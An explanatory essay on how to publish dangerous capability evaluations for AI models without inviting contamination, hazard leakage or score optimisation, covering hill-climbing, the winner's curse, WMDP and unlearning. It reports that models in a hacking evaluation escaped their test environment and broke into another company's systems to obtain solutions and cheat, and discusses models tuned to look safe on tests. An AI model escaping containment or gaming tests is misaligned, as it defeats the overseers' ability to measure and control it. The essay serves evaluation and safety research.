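# Releasing dangerous capability evaluations without giving developers a target to optimise against

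## What a dangerous capability evaluation is and what its release gives away

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something seriously harmful, such as breaking into a computer network or making a biological weapon. AI companies, government bodies and independent testing groups run these tests on new models, usually before release. Companies and governments base high-stakes release decisions partly on the results, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks.

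A dangerous capability evaluation is most useful when people other than its author can run and check it. But releasing it carries risks that releasing an ordinary exam does not. The questions may teach a reader something hazardous, AI models may pick up the answers from the internet, and a developer may keep adjusting a model until it gets the score the developer wants. Researchers have proposed several ways to avoid these problems, including substitute questions and sealed hardware. Some of these come from official statistics, where agencies have long had to publish totals while keeping individual records secret.

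### What counts as a dangerous capability

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes dangerous capability evaluations, which assess what a model is able to do, from alignment evaluations, which assess what it is inclined to do. It lists nine dangerous capabilities, including offensive hacking, manipulation, weapons acquisition and "self-proliferation", meaning that a model can break out of its developer's systems and keep itself running elsewhere.

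Many impressive skills are harmless, so a test author needs a way to decide which ones are dangerous. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), defines a skill as dangerous if it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". By this definition, a test should measure what a particular person can achieve with the model that they couldn't achieve without it.

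Two biology results that CSIS cites show how much depends on the choice of task. In one study, non-experts using a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage work itself. Someone who saw only the figure of 4.7 would get a poor idea of the risk. (So would someone who relied on the laboratory trial today, since the models in it are more than a year old.)

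### The parts of an evaluation

Both of those were uplift studies, which compare people who have a model with people who don't. Evaluators also use red-teaming, in which experts try to get a model to give harmful help, and benchmarks, which test every model on the same fixed set of questions or tasks. Benchmarks are the easiest of the three to copy and share, so releasing them poses the biggest problem.

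An invented example shows the parts. Real biology benchmarks often include troubleshooting questions about laboratory procedures; here bread stands in for the laboratory:

> A baker stirs dried yeast into water at 70 °C, mixes in flour and salt, and leaves the dough in a warm room for three hours. It does not rise. What should the baker change?

The answer key gives the correct answer to this item, which is to use much cooler water because water at 70 °C kills yeast. A scoring program sends the item to the model, compares the reply with the key and records a 1 or a 0. If the reply is free text, a second language model often makes the comparison. In a hacking test, the key may be a program that checks whether the model got into the target machine.

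The score is the share of items the model got right. The report explains which version of the model was tested, what tools and how many attempts it had, and what the score implies about danger. A score alone is less informative than it seems. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry department for an international network of government testing bodies, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 items correctly. The 95% confidence interval, which allows for chance in the test author's choice of items, runs from 74% to 89%. For a model that answers 27 of 33 items correctly, the same kind of calculation gives roughly 66% to 91%.

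A low score is also weaker evidence than a high one. A model that solves the bread problem has shown that it can, but a model that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt, more attempts or the right software around it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of one class of flaw. Another project, Naptime, gave the same model better tools and a better procedure, and it then exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly.

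### Who is involved

The test author writes the questions and the answer key. Scale AI, a company that builds data and tests for AI developers, is a current example. *DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes its benchmark on chemistry that serves both legitimate research and weapons. US government experts helped to set the benchmark's scope and question types. The developer trains the model and often writes tests too. Outside evaluators test other people's models. For instance, ARC Evals tested GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. Governments commission tests, run them and increasingly attach consequences to the results.

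Dangerous capability evaluations are meant to help stop malicious users. A malicious user may be a novice with a chatbot or a state with its own laboratories, and the same published page is much more useful to one than to the other. A malicious user may also be a kind of developer, since anyone can download an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters are public) and train it further.

Developers need good tests more than anyone, because they have to decide whether a model is safe to release. But they also gain the most from a favourable score, and only they can keep changing the model until it gets one.

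### Three separate losses

Releasing a test can expose hazardous information, and withholding the answer key removes only part of the hazard, because the questions can be informative too. If bread were a weapon, the answer key would be part of the recipe. But a novice could learn from a question alone that the yeast goes into water before the flour, that the temperature is probably important, and that three hours is long enough to notice a failure. ISED notes that effective tests in weapons and hacking may need detailed question-and-answer pairs on how to make weapons or carry out attacks, and Shevlane and colleagues add that a malicious user could train a model on them directly.

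They also say that the methods evaluators use to draw a capability out of a model are hazardous, and so are some results. They compare these results to the atomic bomb, whose most valuable secret in the 1940s was, by one account, that it could be built.

Contamination is a separate problem that occurs when test material reaches a model, through training or search, and the score stops measuring ability. If the bread item and its answer are on a public web page, the next model may have been trained on that page and answer correctly from memory. This can happen even when an item poses no hazard to people, as with the bread item. Test authors sometimes include a "canary string", a unique piece of text that lets developers filter the page out of their training data, but ISED regards keeping any public text out of training sets as generally difficult. A developer can also use the released items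 to generate thousands of similar ones and train on those. For that reason, ISED concludes that only withholding a large proportion of a test substantially reduces the risk.

A model may be able to obtain test material that was never published. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing an internal hacking evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to CSIS, the models did so to obtain the test's solutions and cheat. Storing an unpublished answer key on a server keeps it out of the training data, but a model with internet access and the skills being tested may still be able to fetch it.

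The remaining loss can occur even if the items and answers stay private. Once a score is visible and something depends on it, a developer can repeatedly change the model and keep whatever moves the score in the direction they want, which is called hill-climbing. Developers often want a lower score on a dangerous capability, although a malicious developer, or one selling a hacking tool, would try to raise it. To lower the score, a model might learn to answer questions in the style of the bread item badly while still giving excellent advice about flat dough when the question is worded differently. Shevlane and colleagues compare deliberate training of this kind to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars met emissions limits in the test and exceeded them on the road. They think a weaker version can occur without bad intent, because if developers abandon every model that fails, the models that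 remain will include some that are good at looking safe.

Preventing one of these losses doesn't necessarily prevent the others. Gray Swan, an AI security company, keeps the items in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* benchmark private so that they stay out of training data, but publishes every model's result. In November 2026, its table of 54 models listed a 1.4% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against chemical misuse in one attempt, and a 5.7% chance for Gemini 4 Neon. These figures measure safeguards rather than raw capability, but the problem of release is the same. Private items address contamination and keep the attack text from the public, but developers can still optimise against the published ranking, which gives scores to one decimal place.

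Redaction, by contrast, protects people but does not stop a model from memorising the published questions. The *Issue Brief* on biology evaluations from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, recommends publishing one example question with hazardous details, such as the name of the virus, removed. Memorisation is tolerable for a single example, but it would ruin a whole test published this way.

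### The case for release

Outsiders often cannot tell whether a test is any good. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually fail to explain how their results, which often look strong, support their claims that the models are safe. It also argues that the companies share too little for outsiders to judge how much weak testing methods understate what the models can do.

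*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) discusses a private 33-question benchmark of bioweapons knowledge described in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4. Readers of the report cannot tell whether the questions require looking up facts or something harder. The paper argues that publishing one example question would tell outsiders a good deal while preserving many of the benefits of secrecy.

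Release also lets other laboratories adopt a test and compare results on it. *LLM Olympiad* (2026), although it favours sealed exams, credits transparency and easy reproduction with making several open benchmarks influential. The strongest evidence for release may be the jump from 5% to 71% on CyberSecEval 2. A second team ran the existing test better and showed that the original figure had badly understated the danger. The team could not have done this from a description of the test in a report, however detailed.

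Secrecy in government raises the same worry with higher stakes. A US executive order of June 2026 set up a classified benchmark for the hacking ability of AI models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outside expert can catch errors. It recommends independent assessors with security clearance, but does not call for the benchmark to be published.

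Hiding the rules around the testing is harder to justify than hiding the test items. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not released it by September 10, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported. It later declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that this benefits the big companies, which have read the rules, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

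### The case against

The plainest argument against releasing an evaluation is that nobody can take it back. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that publication helps both attackers and defenders, and that the balance depends partly on whether an adequate defence is possible. A software company can patch a flaw once it knows about it, but there is no comparable patch for a method of making a pathogen. This suggests that a biology item should face a higher bar for release than a hacking item about a flaw that engineers have already fixed.

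The Frontier Model Forum adds that a report can create "attention hazards" by pointing malicious people towards a route they had not considered, even if it contains no instructions. Shevlane and colleagues also worry that a developer that reads a competitor's scores before launch may learn that it is behind, since dangerous capabilities tend to rise with general ability, and cut its own safety work to catch up.

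The Forum's members are the companies under test and have commercial reasons to keep things private, but their brief still puts research questions, broad methods, headline results and limitations in the public tier. It reserves private datasets for those who need them to make decisions. ISED, which starts from a presumption of maximum transparency, would withhold much the same datasets. The brief also reports that some experts favour fuller disclosure when a developer claims that its model *lacks* a capability. This seems right, because a reassuring score can result from poor testing or deliberate hill-climbing.

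So the two sides agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Most of what AI Lab Watch wants is explanation, and explanation rarely requires publishing the items. The real conflict is over letting outsiders run a test, which ordinarily means giving them the items and some way to mark the answers, and over how much detail to publish about scores. On scores, *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a proposal from the research group FAR.AI, sets as a minimum that companies disclose whether a model exceeds a danger threshold chosen in advance, and asks them to consider publishing raw scores too. Each choice exposes something different:

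| What is released | Hazardous information reaches people | Test material reaches models | Score becomes something to optimise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | Yes; a question can reveal the hard step | Yes | Partly; a developer must supply its own answers |
| Items with answers | Yes, the worst case | Yes | Yes; anyone can score any model at will |
| A way to check answers | Some; it confirms a correct guess | Some; confirmed guesses can become training data | Yes, if checks are unlimited |
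| Exact scores | Little, beyond the fact that a capability exists | Little from any one score | Yes |
| Coarse scores | Little | Less than exact scores | Yes, with weaker feedback |
| A verdict (above or below a threshold) | Little | Very little | Yes, chiefly near the threshold |

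## How a published test becomes a target for optimisation

In hill-climbing, a developer repeatedly changes the model, scores it, and keeps or discards the change based on the score. The change can be new training data, a reworded instruction or better tools, and the developer doesn't need to know why it helped.

Suppose a model scores 50% on a benchmark of questions like the one about the bread. The developer trains it on cookery books and keeps them in the training data because the score rises to 54%. The developer then adds an instruction to think about temperatures, but removes it when the score drops to 53%. After fifty rounds of such changes the model might score 70%, even though nobody at the company has read any of the questions. It may or may not have become better at baking.

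### What a developer needs

The most direct way to optimise against a test is to train on its items. A developer can do this without scoring any model outputs, but needs the items and the correct answers, which may come from the answer key, hired experts or a stronger model.

Selecting among versions takes much less information, because the developer only has to know which one scored best. One total score per version is enough, even if the server hides every item and answer.

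A developer can also use the score as a training reward. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program grades each attempt, and training makes the well-graded kind of attempt more likely. This calls for tasks to attempt and a grader that the developer can run many thousands of times. A grade for each answer is also far more useful than one total for the whole test, because a total gives no sign of which answers were good. A published benchmark with its answer key supplies all of this. A server that scores a few versions a month is nearly useless as a source of reward, but it still allows selection. (With enough well-chosen submissions, a developer can even work out hidden answers from the totals, and then train on those too.)

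### Pushing a score up or down

A developer might want a higher score for prestige, or to check whether a dangerous tool it is building is improving. The reasons for wanting a lower score come from the consequences that companies and governments attach to results. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, a talk by the policy lead of a nonprofit that builds dangerous capability evaluations, describes one common view that these tests should set thresholds that trigger information security requirements. Strong security is expensive, so a developer whose model scores just above a threshold has a financial reason to bring the score just below it.

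A developer can use the same loop to raise or lower a score, changing only which versions it keeps. How much harm this does depends on whether the ability changes along with the score. In overfitting, the score changes without the ability changing, because the developer has fitted the model to these particular items or to luck. The change in score would disappear on fresh items that test the same skill.

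| | Overfitting: only the score moves | The ability moves too |
|---|---|---|
| Score pushed up | The model looks more dangerous than it is | The model is more dangerous |
| Score pushed down | The model looks safer than it is | The model is safer |

Overfitting is most harmful when a developer optimises a model to score lower, because a dangerous model is then released with a reassuring score. If the optimisation really removes the dangerous ability, the developer has done what everyone wanted. Some attempt this with "unlearning", often checked on a public substitute test called WMDP. When a developer optimises for a higher score, overfitting mostly just causes a false alarm, which may delay a release for no reason. It is worse if the model really gains the dangerous ability, since the developer has then used a safety test to make a model more dangerous.

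### Picking the best of many scores

Overfitting can happen without any training on the test items. Suppose a developer has 16 versions of a model, each of which would answer half of all possible bread questions correctly. On a test of 100 items, each version's score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. On average, the highest of 16 independent draws from a normal distribution lies 1.77 standard errors above the mean, and the lowest lies equally far below it. The highest score will therefore be about 59% and the lowest about 41%, even though the versions are equally good. If the danger threshold is 45%, the developer can release the version that scored 41% and truthfully report that it passed.

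Real versions of one model tend to fail the same items, which makes the spread smaller. A longer test also helps, but halving the error takes four times as many items.

The top score on a benchmark tends to be too high because the winner is partly chosen for its luck, a bias statisticians call the winner's curse. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated its size on 14 public benchmarks. They drew random samples of each benchmark's items, ranked the models on each sample, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the whole test. Luck matters more in a small sample, so they scaled the excess down to match the size of the full benchmark. They found that the top published scores were 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points too high. As a check, they picked winners on one half of the items and rescored them on the other half. The raw winning scores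 differed from the rescored results by 2.4 points on average, and the corrected scores by 0.7.

One of the 14 was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which a model has to fix real software bugs. Two models shared the lead at 79.2%, and Xu and colleagues estimate that this score is 0.9 points too high. The record on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Scores near the bottom of a ranking tend to be too low for the same reason, so a model that comes out as the least dangerous of many probably ranks there partly by luck. Keeping the test items private doesn't help, because the bias comes from chance, not leaked answers.

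In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that individual companies were testing many versions of their models at once on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between answers from two anonymous models. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4, and the site let some companies publish only their best result. To see how much this could raise a score, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the same site, but it is hard to see how that could explain the gap between two identical copies.

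The same thing happens when a developer tunes only a model's instructions. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, tuned prompts for 11 open-weight models on maths and law questions. Reporting the best prompt's score gave results that averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value. Some of that gap reflects real differences between prompts rather than luck, because the reference value gives weight to every shortlisted prompt, including the worse ones.

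### Training on public tests

Training can raise a score much more than selection can. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues trained a model on a fixed amount of data and varied how much of it came from Chatbot Arena. As the Arena share increased from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test of similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its performance on other tasks hardly improved. A developer with plenty of data resembling a test can therefore greatly raise a model's score on it without making the model much better in general.

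The fullest evidence of contamination comes from SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes using one model to prompt three others, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about the benchmark's tasks. All three could reproduce the original human fix or the exact wording of the problem for at least some tasks. Gemini needed only a task's ID to give details of the description and the fix, down to the line numbers. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden checks required a parameter that the task description never asked for, and the model's written reasoning recalled the parameter from the software's release notes.

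Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, measured how much of the score comes from memory by disguising the software. They reworded the task descriptions, renamed files and functions, and reordered and rewrote code while keeping its behaviour the same. The success rates of four models fell by between 6.0 and 14.4 points. On tasks created after the models' release, the same disguise left success rates steady, which they would not have been if unfamiliar names simply made tasks harder. Memory is therefore the best explanation for most of the drop.

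Neither study shows that anyone cheated. The tasks come from popular open-source projects, which developers train on anyway. Some developers also correct for the problem. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic's release notes for Claude Opus 4.7 describe screening SWE-bench items for signs of memorisation and excluding suspicious ones from the headline scores. In a dangerous capability evaluation, though, even unintentional contamination makes the score wrong.

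OpenAI's first remedy was to recommend a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Success rates on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported that between 27% and 34% of the 731 public tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. Even if only 27% were broken, at least 7 points of the 80.3% must have come from broken tasks. Models may have passed these without memorising the answers, because some have lax checks that accept incomplete fixes. Much of the 57-point rise may well be real progress in programming, but the score alone doesn't show how much.

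### Real gains survive secrecy

To separate the two, a researcher has to run the loop and then score the result on items the loop never used. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, did this with small open-weight Qwen models. Each model started with a one-sentence instruction for a task. In every round it received the current instruction and four examples of failures, and wrote four new versions. The program scored these on a fixed set of 16, 64 or 256 items and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. After up to 20 rounds, the researchers scored the final instruction on 600 other items.

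With 16 items, the loop's own score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on the 600 fresh items. With 256 items, the gap was only 1 to 5 points. Real improvement varied greatly between tasks. When the task was sorting bank customers' queries, the 16-item loops' own scores rose by 12.5 points but real accuracy did not improve, so the whole gain was overfitting. When the task was sorting questions by type, the same procedure raised the smaller model's real accuracy by about 14 points, which shows that a loop can overfit heavily and still produce a much better system.

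Lengthening a test can make its scores more accurate but also make it a better target for optimisation. On the question-sorting task, going from 16 items to 256 made the score more accurate, but it also raised the real gain from 14 points to 24, because the longer test was a better guide for the hill-climber. This didn't happen on every task (on school maths, no loop gained more than about 3 points, whatever the length of the test), but the reasoning applies generally, since a developer who wants real ability needs a test that ranks versions correctly, and a good test does that. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion mathematically. It finds that the bias from picking the best of many is mainly a small-sample effect and becomes negligible once one candidate has pulled clearly ahead, by which point the developer has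 probably found the best version.

This is why the usual protections work unevenly. Hiding the answers makes them hard to memorise. Blurring the scores makes it hard to pick out changes that scored well by luck, as does the Ladder, a leaderboard that shows a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best. Testing on fresh items detects overfitting after it has happened. When Hu and Tang scored the first and last instructions on just 64 unused items, the average overstatement disappeared, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

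A model that has become more capable will still score higher when test items are hidden or replaced with fresh ones, or when scores are rounded to the nearest ten, because the test is designed to detect that improvement. Rounding does slow a developer down, since small improvements no longer show and the developer has to take bigger steps or more of them. But a score that lets a regulator tell a dangerous model from a harmless one also lets the developer tell which of its own versions is more dangerous. The regulator could keep the result to itself, but then the developer would lack information it needs to decide whether the model is safe to release.

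Keeping the test items secret works better against a developer that wants a low score, because the developer can't train the model to fail those particular questions. It could still train the model to do badly on anything that looks like a test of the dangerous subject, so secrecy makes false reassurance harder to produce but doesn't rule it out.

### Would anyone optimise for harm?

People who work on AI safety disagree about how much to worry about real gains on weapons and hacking tests. One view is that no mainstream company would try to raise its score on such a test, because it can't sell help with a bioweapon and a high score brings security requirements and bad publicity. Decision-makers also badly need to know how close models are to helping terrorists or criminals. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, makes a similar argument in a call for research proposals, saying that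 governments and regulators need robust, reliable measurements to respond well to advances in AI. On this view, the benefit of having the tests easily outweighs the small chance that someone uses one as a training goal.

The concern is arguably dishonest developers and malicious groups with open-weight models, rather than mainstream companies. Those developers and groups can also run the optimisation loop, and with few resources. The smallest loops that Hu and Tang ran used a 1.5-billion-parameter model, changed only the instruction, and needed at most 1,280 graded answers to compare all the candidates.

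But their results also partly support the optimists, because the low-cost loop soon stopped finding improvements. When the researchers restarted a newer Qwen model from an instruction that was already good, loops with 256 items gained only 4.3 real points on one task and 1.8 on the other, and loops with 16 items gained nothing. Repeated scoring seems mostly to draw out ability that a poor setup had left unused, which can be a lot, as the jump from 5% to 71% on CyberSecEval 2 showed. It probably won't teach virology to a small model that knows none, though a group that could also train the model might get further. The experiments used sorting and school maths tasks, so they are only a rough guide to long hacking attacks or laboratory work.

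Developers may optimise for dangerous skills without intending harm. Companies want models that can troubleshoot a laboratory procedure for a medical researcher, or find a software flaw for the engineer who will fix it. If a test covers those skills, ordinary product work will raise scores on it. This concern is weakest for test items that are useful only to someone building a weapon. It is stronger for general biology and chemistry, and strongest for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same abilities.

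Tests of automated AI research are especially likely to become targets, because an AI system that can do AI research saves its developer money and speeds up work on the next model. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) observes that companies might be "strongly motivated" to automate their own work once agents are good enough. Scores on SWE-bench Verified have already been used both to track dangerous capabilities and to advertise products. OpenAI says that tracking progress in autonomous software engineering is an important part of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Yet developers across the industry also reported their scores on this benchmark whenever they launched a product.

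Withholding a public test of AI research ability probably wouldn't stop the largest companies from pursuing that ability, because they have private tests. It would mainly leave outsiders less informed. Other developers are more likely to benefit from a public test, because good tests are expensive to make. To produce the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 candidates, with three people checking each one. When it later re-examined 138 of the tasks that one of its models often failed, it still found serious flaws in 59% of them. A well-made public test would give the benefit of that work to developers who could never have paid for it, and hiding the answer key would change little as long as they could still get scores.

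## Publishing safer substitute questions

An author can let outsiders run a test without revealing hazardous questions by publishing substitutes. These cover knowledge closely related to hazardous knowledge, in the hope that a model with one kind usually has the other. Anyone can then run the test, mark the answers and criticise the questions, while a malicious reader learns little.

The best-known substitute test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, which researchers at the Center for AI Safety (a nonprofit), Scale AI and a number of universities released in 2024. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) explain that they made it public because existing tests were private, which kept most researchers from working on the problem, and because each of those tests covered only a few routes to harm.

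### Writing and filtering the questions

WMDP's questions are about precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge. If the recipe for bread were the secret, a precursor question might be about keeping a yeast culture alive, a neighbour question about making a pizza base, and a component question about what kneading does to dough. In WMDP, published research on making known pathogens more dangerous serves as a precursor to designing new ones. The hacking questions separately cover components of a cyberweapon, such as its payload, its trigger and its way of spreading. Some chemistry topics include both harmless and very sensitive questions, and for these WMDP uses questions near the boundary between the two.

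Academics and consultants described how an attacker might proceed in each field, then wrote four-option questions that an attacker might face. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and Li and colleagues dropped anything that experts flagged as sensitive. Biology and chemistry raised the most concern, so two further experts reviewed each question in those fields for sensitivity. Lawyers also helped check the set against US export controls, which restrict the sharing of some technical information. The project cost over $200,000.

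The first release of WMDP had 4,157 questions, according to the announcement, Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*. The current version has 3,668, of which 1,273 are on biology, 1,987 on hacking and 408 on chemistry. In April 2024 the project team removed some hacking questions that were too long to process conveniently, according to a copy of the project's page, Ecosyste.ms' *The WMDP Benchmark*. They also removed biology questions with too little potential for misuse, and credited people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI for help with this. Outsiders were able to improve the test within about two months only because they could read it.

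### A score that ought to fall

Most people who write dangerous capability evaluations worry that developers will optimise against the test, but Li and colleagues invited developers to do so with WMDP. They offered it partly as a benchmark for unlearning, which means training a model to lose specified knowledge. The stated goal was to reduce a model's accuracy on WMDP while keeping its other abilities.

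They also supplied a method, called RMU. It works on the model's internal state, the long list of numbers that the model computes as it reads each word. Training minimises a sum of two penalties:

> average of ‖new − c·u‖² over hazardous text + α × average of ‖new − old‖² over ordinary text

Here "new" is the internal state of the model in training and "old" is the original model's. The vector u is a fixed random direction, c is a scaling number and α sets the balance between the two penalties. The first penalty pushes the model's internal state towards a meaningless one on hazardous text. The second keeps it close to the original on all other text. The researchers used scientific papers and computer code as the hazardous text, rather than the WMDP questions, because they wanted a method that removed knowledge of the subject and not just of the test questions.

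The scores fell a long way. A model that guesses at random gets 25% on WMDP. The last column is MMLU, a general exam across 57 subjects:

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP hacking | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

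Performance fell more in some subjects than the averages show. Yi-34B's score on ordinary virology fell from 57.2% to 22.3%, and its score on computer security from 84% to 46%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these losses would hurt defenders too, and suggest that companies give approved researchers the original model. They didn't try to make models unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the loss of general ability.

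### Whether the knowledge had gone

Li and colleagues found that simple classifiers trained on the internal states of the unlearned models could identify the right answers only slightly more often than chance. But when they trained an unlearned model further on text about hacking, its WMDP score recovered. They consider this outside the threat they were addressing, since a company that keeps its model on its own servers can apply unlearning as the last step before release. That defence is fair for such companies but doesn't apply to open-weight models.

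A later paper, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), reports that several hundred steps of further training, or fewer, consistently undo existing safeguards of this type. In the paper's own experiments, even training on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology quickly undid a method that, like RMU, scrambles the model's internal state on hazardous text. Those articles can't have taught the model virology, so the knowledge must still have been there.

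A more durable approach is never to teach the model the material. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data from which they had filtered out text on dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful uses). These models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the missing material. Yet they could still use hazardous facts when the researchers put those facts in the prompt. A low score on a closed-book test like WMDP therefore doesn't carry over to a model with a search tool. (The researchers point out that a person with the same search tool could look up the facts directly, so the model may add little.)

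Despite this, researchers still use WMDP as a target. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) describes about 25% as the ideal score for an unlearned model. *SAUL* (2026) compares four methods, each tuned to average close to 25% on biology and hacking, and their averages were within half a percentage point of each other. The one method designed to withstand further training scored 41.4% on general knowledge, while the other three scored about 54%. A regulator who saw only the WMDP scores could not have told that method from the rest, even though resistance to retraining matters most for an open-weight model.

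Even 25%, the score expected from random guessing, is an odd ideal for an unlearned model. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, while *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) put the figure at 42%. A model that had lost its biology knowledge but could still use such test-taking strategies could therefore score far above chance. A model that scores 25% has probably lost some of its ability to process the subject, which fits Li and colleagues' own suspicion that RMU may obscure knowledge more than remove it.

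### What a score on substitutes implies

The questions have other weaknesses besides the longest-answer trick. O'Brien and colleagues set aside 405 of the 1,273 biology questions, or 32%, because other language models could guess the answer from the four options alone. They also trained their filtered models on deliberately false biology, expecting scores to fall, but scores often rose. Models can't learn correct facts from false text, so the researchers suspect that the training made them more familiar with the subject and better at exploiting cues in the questions.

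These cues can also make unlearning look less effective than it is. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examines hacking questions on which an unlearned model improved after an attack designed to restore the knowledge. The longest option was correct in 52% of those 21 questions, compared with 14% of the 7 others. The sample is tiny, but some of the improvement may have come from the model relearning to guess from cues such as answer length, rather than from recovered hacking knowledge.

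Better questions would fix much of this, but they would not close the gap between knowing about a subject and being able to do harm with it. A model that can explain pizza bases, yeast cultures and kneading may still be unable to help a novice whose loaf has collapsed. Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but that a model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. A high score on substitute questions is therefore weaker evidence of danger than a high score on a direct test of a dangerous skill.

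*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared how well novices answered written and coding questions with and without language models. The models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17% overall, and from 5.1% to 27.7% on a test of virology troubleshooting. On one benchmark of long-form virology tasks, though, novices scored 53.4% with models and 58.2% without, a difference consistent with chance.

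*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial with 153 participants. The researchers chose models that did well on relevant biology benchmarks, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, 4 of the 77 participants with models completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet. So few participants succeeded that the trial couldn't rule out a large effect in either direction (the 95% interval for the ratio of success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62). The group with models got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, so the models probably did help, but modestly.

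*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds the same pattern in biology more widely, with large gains in information and small, uncertain gains across the whole process from idea to result. This pattern does not justify a conversion rate between benchmark points and laboratory success, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing estimates from written tests, computer-based studies and laboratories. Li and colleagues reasonably argue that automated and outsourced laboratories may make hands-on work easier and so less of a bottleneck, in which case knowledge will matter more than it does now.

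Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) try to narrow the gap in *ABC-Bench* by giving AI agents whole tasks and software tools instead of multiple-choice questions. They argue that a set of tasks should correspond to the steps of a route to harm, so that results on the separate tasks are evidence about the whole route. Their three tasks cover only part of such a route, and the main limitation they name is that an agent can complete them mostly by writing code. They also think the format held back their human experts, who would normally use dedicated design tools.

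WMDP is also becoming less able to distinguish between strong models. GPT-4 scored 82.2% on the biology questions in 2024. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Llama 4 Maverick, which anyone can download, scored 86.4%. That score could partly reflect memorisation, because the questions and answers have been public since 2024. Using safer substitute questions does not prevent this contamination.

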